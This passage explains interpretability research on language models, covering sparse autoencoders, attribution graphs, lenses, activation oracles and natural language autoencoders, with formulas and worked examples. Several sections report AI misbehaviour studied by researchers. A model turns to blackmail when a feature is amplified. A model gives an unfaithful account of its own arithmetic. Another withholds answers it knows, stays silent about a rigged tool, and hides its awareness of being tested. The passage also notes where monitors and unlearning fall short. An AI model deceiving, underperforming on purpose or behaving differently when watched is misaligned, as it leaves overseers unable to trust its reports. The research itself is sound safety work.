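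Elhage and colleagues observed this change when they trained a toy network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the concepts were sparse, it stored more of them at overlapping angles. A large model has thousands of dimensions, and can fit far more directions than that at almost right angles. However, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has disputed that real networks use superposition much, in an essay summarised in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026).

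### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, it should be possible to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that attempts this without labels. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ *x* + *b*ₑ)

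*x̂* = *W*ᵈ *f* + *b*ᵈ

Each column of *W*ᵈ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight.

The three-concept example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary already contains the three correct directions and the activation is (1, 0). Strengths of (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (6, 5, 5) all rebuild it perfectly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Their reconstruction error is therefore the same, but the penalty is λ for the first, 4λ for the second and 16λ for the third, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

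The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. With one active feature of true strength 1, the SAE chooses its estimate *f* to minimise (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which gives *f* = 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.1 the estimate is 0.95, because lowering *f* slightly from 1 reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Later designs reduce this underestimation, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

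### From a direction to a name

Training a sparse autoencoder produces features without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. This is practical for millions of features, but the labels can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature whose automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", although it separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989.

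A stronger check is steering, in which researchers raise or lower an SAE feature's strength to see whether the output changes as the label predicts. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features with nearly identical descriptions, both apparently about green, were active. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second turned out to feed into features for the numerical colour codes used in software. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

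Anthropic then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could use descriptions to tell such features apart. It built ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Opus rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw the passages that most activated each feature, which are the usual basis for a label. The score improved to 0.355 when Opus also saw what each feature feeds into and which output words it promotes. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score is so close to guessing that it suggests a label gives little information about what a feature does. Features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 presented the same difficulty. Amplifying one of them made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario, but amplifying others with similar descriptions did not. A monitor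 built on one of those other features would track talk about desperation and could miss the behaviour.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

SAEs drew wide attention in May 2024, when Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on activations from the model's middle layer, the largest with 34 million entries. They found features for famous people, errors in computer code and deception, many of which responded to the same concept in several languages. Amodei later summarised the result as more than 30 million features. That figure is closer to the size of the largest dictionary than to the number of working concepts, because only about 12 million of its entries activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

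Even so, the dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Amodei has guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, but nobody knows how to count them.

One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal strength and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic put this version online for a day, and users found that it steered almost any conversation to the bridge. This showed that the feature could cause the behaviour expected from its label, though at a setting far outside the model's normal range, as in the mortgage experiment. Researchers learn more about what the model does in ordinary use by suppressing a feature that is already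 active, as in the question about grass.

### The setbacks of 2025

Researchers could not easily tell from the early results whether SAEs had found the concepts a model uses or only concepts that people find easy to name, because no list of the true concepts exists to check against. Several groups therefore tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, and compared them with simpler methods.

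*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tests whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts. It compares ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation, with probes that use only selected SAE features. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar data, and the SAE probes did worse. The team had expected SAE probes to generalise better to unfamiliar attacks, because a feature that represents harm itself should carry over where an accidental pattern would not. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had overinvested in them.

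Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also made the tasks harder in ways that ought to favour SAEs: few training examples, groups of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. To avoid choosing the best method in hindsight, they imagined a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options did not meaningfully improve average performance, and SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

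A feature that responded to the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it represented the English phrase rather than the idea. The share of comparisons that SAE probes won rose to 19.6% when they could use every token in a passage instead of just the last, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could do the same.

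SAEs also did worse than simple methods at steering, which had looked like one of their strengths. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, took concepts from the labels of SAE features in two small Gemma models and compared ways to make the models write about each one. A language model judged whether each response included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and the benchmark combined these judgments into a score from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89, compared with about 0.17 for steering with SAE features. Part of the problem was the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering — If You Select the Right Features* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, improved the SAE scores two- to threefold by discarding features that had little effect on the output. This made SAEs competitive with some methods that need labelled examples,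 and it fits Anthropic's later finding that features with the same description can have quite different effects.

Two other results raised doubts about the features themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred across runs. No single dictionary is therefore the definitive list of the model's concepts. This does not prove that the features are artefacts, because each run may find a different part of a very large set. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied SAEs to untrained networks and obtained features that scored about as well on automatic labelling as those from trained networks. A feature that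 is easy to name may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

### Discovery instead of detection

Supporters of SAEs reply that most of these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe should win when someone can supply labelled examples, because it is trained directly on them, but nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody has thought of. The bank can build a probe for religion, but if its model were reacting to something the staff had never considered, such as the applicant's choice of email provider, only an open-ended search could suggest it. The bank could then test the suspicion with paired applications, so it would not need the SAE to be an accurate detector.

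The reply is sound but limited, and some of the negative studies partly support it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one of the most useful features responded mainly to full stops. The machine-written texts ended with a full stop more often, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about style. But the researchers then found the same flaw by checking which words activated an ordinary probe. That method works when someone already has a labelled dataset they suspect is flawed, but it would not help with a model's unprompted behaviour.

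Anthropic's researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to investigate worrying model behavior, according to the June 2026 edition of the company's *Circuits Updates*. They start with a transcript of the behavior, look at which features are active, and turn the interesting ones into probes for other transcripts or trace them in attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another. They describe the work as unwieldy because an SAE produces results for every token. If 100 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token reply yields 100,000 feature activations, many of them related to grammar or word choice.

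Researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole reply before training the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reduces the 100,000 feature activations for a reply to 100. In one exchange, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95 instead of 88. The most active features of the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a reply 77% of the time. However, the averaged features were worse for identifying which of ten replies they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features. The judge was assessing descriptions, so its preference does not show that the features influenced the reply.

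Discovery may not need an SAE at all. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap went back to individual neurons, which need no second network and, unlike SAE features, do not vary between SAE training runs. They chose neurons by what activated them and what the neurons added to the residual stream. In open-weight models, these neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models score poorly on tests of that knowledge, which would normally count in favour of release, but in most cases the training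 appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

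## Tracing the steps that produce one answer

A list of active concepts doesn't show how the model gets from one concept to the next. A bank might find features for religion and heavy debt active during a refusal without learning whether either one led to it. A "circuit" is a set of components, and the connections between them, that produces some behaviour. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding circuits one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

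### Building an attribution graph

The method begins by replacing part of the model with something easier to read. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation at one point in the network, but it does not imitate the computation between two points. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a transcoder, which receives the same input as a feed-forward block and learns to predict the block's output as a sum of a few features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted outputs at that layer and all later ones:

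*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ *x*ₖ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁→ₗ *a*₁ + *D*₂→ₗ *a*₂ + … + *D*ₗ→ₗ *a*ₗ

Here *x*ₖ is the residual stream at layer *k*, *a*ₖ is the list of feature strengths at that layer, and *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted output of the feed-forward block at layer *l*. *E* and *D* are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active on each token.

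The transcoder only roughly copies the feed-forward blocks it replaces. When the researchers used one in place of all these blocks in a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the copy. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between each of the transcoder's outputs and the real one, and add it back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier token) at their values in the original. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work the same way inside.

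With the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of *s* on *t* = strength of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

A feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas feature (strength 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals (strength 3, weight 0.4) and 0.8 from an error node. The total is 4, and the Texas feature supplies half of it. If a Dallas feature supplies 60% of the Texas feature's own input, the path from Dallas through Texas accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the input to the Austin feature.

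Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They put the direct shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, into a matrix *A*. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the influence of two-step paths, such as the one from Dallas through Texas, and adding up paths of every length gives the total:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

They then discard the features and connections with little total influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten of the graph's nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

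A person then groups the remaining features by the role they play in the prompt. In one example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered, and the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried could produce all the groups they needed. The grouped graph is a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

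### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a direct one. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The two groups together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

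The researchers then suppressed each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

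Suppression can make an answer wrong for many reasons, so replacing the intermediate step is a better test. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then reran the Dallas sentence with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce. Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but only with stronger activation, perhaps because they fit the circuit less naturally.

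These tests are not fully independent of the graph. To intervene on a cross-layer feature, the researchers fix the activations across a range of layers, and within that range the effects automatically agree with the graph. They usually try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

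Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts writing the line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, because language models write one token at a time. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The planned word also affected earlier words in the line, such as "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

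In a random sample of 25 other poems, they activated features for a chosen word, either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. Researchers have since repeated the rhyme experiment with verbalizers, language models trained to describe activations in sentences.

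The arithmetic example bears more directly on whether a model's own explanations are faithful. Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95. One group of features estimates the sum at around 92. Another gets the last digit, 5, from a memorised rule for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Together, these give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

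Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Haiku's having learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, but having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote. Its explanation is false even though its answer is right and the model has no apparent reason to mislead anyone. A bank that asks its loan model to justify a refusal may likewise get only a standard justification.

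The circuit also predicts the model's behaviour beyond sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a journal citation, where the model had to add the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998, as expected, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. Other predictions were less exact. In the original sum, suppressing the features for the final 6 gave 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9, but suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

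### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts, the circuits they describe capture a small fraction of what the model computes.

Error nodes account for some of the rest. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started at error nodes. Unusual text makes this worse. When someone asked Haiku for malware in a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why it refused. Disguised requests like this one are where a developer would most want an explanation.

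The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Haiku invents a fact, a researcher has to ask why those features are inactive, but must already suspect them to add them to the graph.

Interpreting the graphs takes a lot of work. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token of output, so at two hours per graph, one person would need about a working year to interpret the graphs for a 1,000-token answer. Transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. Even taken together, the graphs for separate tokens do not explain why an agent chose a plan.

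Some researchers try to reduce the work by choosing which tokens to trace. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into one graph per sentence. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) takes real benchmark failures and traces why the model preferred the wrong token. On one mathematics problem, the written reasoning contributed very little to that preference. Most of the influence came from internal biases, above all the marker that opens every text. This is evidence that the model didn't rely on its written reasoning, but it doesn't explain where the bias came from. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) studies longer chains of logic, but mostly on synthetic problems with an explicit structure, so its circuits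 may not carry over to ordinary prose.

### Explaining where attention goes

Holding the attention patterns fixed also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the model's answer to features on the correct option but doesn't show how the model picked that option. The decision in the mortgage experiments was also a choice between A and B, so a graph of a refusal could leave out the same step.

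Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a score, and the score determines how much information the head takes from it. Leaving aside details that vary between models, the score is a product of the residual streams at the two tokens. If each stream is a sum of features, the product splits into one term for each pair of features:

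score = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + …) · *W*(*k*₁ + *k*₂ + …) = Σ *q*ᵢ · *W* *k*ⱼ

Here the *q*ᵢ are features of the token that is reading, the *k*ⱼ are features of the token it reads from, and *W* holds the head's weights. In the question about the war, an important pair combined a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a feature marking a correct answer. Moving the correct-answer feature to another option shifted the model's choice. The researchers could not fully trace how the correct-answer feature became active on 1945, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

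In November 2025, Anthropic used this extension to study a behaviour across 129 two-option questions instead of a single prompt. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. The correct-answer feature was still stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model still had the information. A feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative was interfering with the heads that normally find the right option. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

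This is relevant to distinguishing deliberate underperformance on a safety test from real inability. Without relying on anything the model wrote, the researchers could tell whether Haiku was withholding an answer or didn't know it. But they used easy questions whose answers they already knew, and Haiku is much weaker than Astra. Parts of the mechanism also remained unclear, including how the refusal feature interacted with the error terms.

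Attention heads are still hard to describe. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined four of Haiku's heads on a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line, also links the two halves of a year and the fragments of long words. Another directs attention to the item that does not belong. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, one of them wrongly, this head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others in 98% of cases. But many passages of ordinary text that strongly activated the head did not clearly fit this pattern, so the researchers regard the pattern as only part of what the head does.

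### Replication and automation

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released code for building attribution graphs on open-weight models, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. Other groups have built their own tools, such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Neuronpedia added the tool for studying attention heads in June 2026, and the tool now covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Explaining attention is still not routine. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, treats attention patterns as fixed.

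A task whose mechanism researchers already know is a good test of the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, which must complete the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and examined those that most influenced the answer.

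Goodfire found many relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but how they produced the answer was less clear. The feature with the most influence on the answer 18 strongly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another had an effect only when the war started in 1711. A third, among the more influential, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire regards the result as validating the method, and suggests that choosing features from many prompts instead of one might give a cleaner circuit. The experiment is good evidence that the method finds relevant parts, but it would have been hard to work out the simple rule from this graph alone.

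Researchers are making progress on automating the slowest step, interpreting the graph. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that builds graphs for Llama 3.1 8B, including for questions like the one about Dallas. The system describes what in the input activates each group of components and what that group contributes to the output. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the descriptions into a summary. Including a component's effects is sensible, since similar information helped Opus 4.7 distinguish similar-looking features. But an automatic summary can be as misleading as a human one, so someone still has to test it by intervening in the model.

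### When several circuits fit the same answer

Two circuits can each account for an answer because the model uses both. Suppose the model answers "Austin" whenever the features for Austin receive a total input of at least 2. Suppose also that the route through Texas supplies 3 and the shortcut from Dallas supplies 2. Either route is enough, so removing one leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the answer could report the shortcut and miss the route through Texas, or the reverse. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes in Haiku for almost every prompt they investigated. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when they block some attention heads, later heads compensate, so a component can matter even if removing it has little effect.

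The choice of tool can also produce disagreement. Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two types of transcoder. The type whose features each write to a single layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer type merged that chain into features at the first layer. The longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the shorter graph could not show. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the mechanism if the original model contains that loop. Both graphs describe copies of the model that the researchers had corrected to match its output, so comparing outputs cannot show which graph is right. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting weights find different features, so two transcoders of the same type would probably produce different graphs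 too.

Some rival accounts may be compatible. In concurrent work, Kantamneni and Tegmark described how language models add numbers using repeating cycles, like those on a clock. Ameisen and colleagues think their rough and exact features are largely versions of that method, although the cycles do not capture all of them. They add that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

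Interventions can rule out some of the candidates. The switch to Sacramento, for example, rules out any account in which the state plays no part. But the interventions in these studies usually change whole groups of features at once, and the same result can fit several detailed circuits. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the original model and its corrected copy, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged considerably over further layers.

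It is therefore an overstatement to call one graph "the explanation" of an answer, though how much this matters depends on the purpose. Suppose a model refuses a loan, and every circuit that fits the refusal implies that the model would have approved the loan if the application had not mentioned religion. The applicant then has a reason for the refusal, whichever circuit is correct. It is harder to be sure how the model will treat untested applications, because circuits whose predictions match on every case so far may differ on the next. Luger and colleagues, for instance, examined examples suggesting that the head that links the halves of a year works for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in turn, it responded strongly only up to 1986.

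## Translating a model's internal states into words

A person needs hours to interpret one attribution graph, and a sparse autoencoder's features mean little until someone labels them. Other methods turn an activation directly into words. A lens gives a ranked list of words, while a verbalizer writes whole sentences, which are much easier to use but can be fluent and false.

### Lenses

A model gets its final token scores by multiplying the last layer's residual stream by a fixed matrix *W*. The logit lens does the same to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

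logit lens = softmax(*W* norm(*h*ₗ))

Here, norm rescales the residual stream and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens's output is often unreadable in early layers because a model doesn't keep a concept in the same coordinates in every layer. If an early layer stored "Texas" in the first coordinate and the last layer stored it in the second, the logit lens would read the wrong coordinate.

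The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer alters the final residual stream, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix *J*ₗ for each layer, which the lens applies first:

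Jacobian lens = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ *h*ₗ))

Because of the averaging, the lens lists words that an activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not the model says them in this one. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations sometimes made the model behave maliciously when it hadn't before, which is good evidence that they had been affecting its behaviour.

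The lens handles only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described a refinement called the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and fits a separate matrix to each. It then combines these into one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But the output is still a list of tokens, so a reader who sees "fake" in it has to guess what the model represents as fake.

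### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In the usual set-up, as described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers insert the activations at reserved places in the oracle's prompt, one for each token of the original text, and add a question in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a diverse mix of tasks. These oracles worked in unfamiliar settings and did at least as well as the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks.

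Activation oracles are still hard to rely on. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues note in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that oracles invent details and often give answers too vague to be wrong. Oracles can also succeed by "text inversion", which means inferring the surrounding text from the activations and then answering as any reader of that text could. An oracle for the bank's loan model might detect that an application mentions religion and guess that religion affected the decision.

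To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. Together with other changes to the training, this raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Repeating a question also helps. In one test, a model concealed a word and the oracle named it correctly 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases produced one.

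The question can also suggest an answer, a problem that methods without questions avoid. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess yes without finding any evidence of this in the activation. Anthropic's researchers found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published a method of this kind in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and the reconstructor turns *z* back into an activation *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared error between the two activations:

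loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

A text that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain a lot of information about the activation, so the researchers can train the pair without knowing the right description of any activation.

The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start". They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model would need to represent at each point to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

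These summaries are only another model's guesses, so the next stage trains on the reconstruction error instead. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the training procedure can't trace the error back through a choice of words. This training makes descriptions with smaller errors more likely. A description can produce a small error without being readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

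The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA's error with the error of always guessing the average activation. If that guess has an error of 0.8 and the NLA an error of 0.24, then:

FVE = 1 − 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.7

A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than the average. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

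### An edited rhyme and replies in Russian

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the couplet that had shown Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme. They gave the first line, ending in "grab it", to Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference:

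Δ = *ĥ*(edited text) − *ĥ*(original text)

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the activation at the line break can influence the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because steering towards a text full of the word "mouse" might make a model say "mouse" even if it had no plan to. Another experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common,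 even though the edit named no number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The NLA also helped researchers find a fault in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the verbalizer mentioned that language well before the switch and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

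In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was reusing it, and an attribution graph supported this. In both investigations, the researchers took a hypothesis from the NLA and then checked it by another method, which is how they recommend using it.

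### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested, but that count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 when unprompted (2.3% compared with 11.0%), but identified tests more often when the institute asked afterwards (45.5% compared with 12.5%).

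Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for awareness of being tested that Opus 4.6 did not express. They chose 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and had a language model judge whether any description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186 descriptions.

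Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding showed signs that the model was aware of being tested, although it never said so in those runs. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

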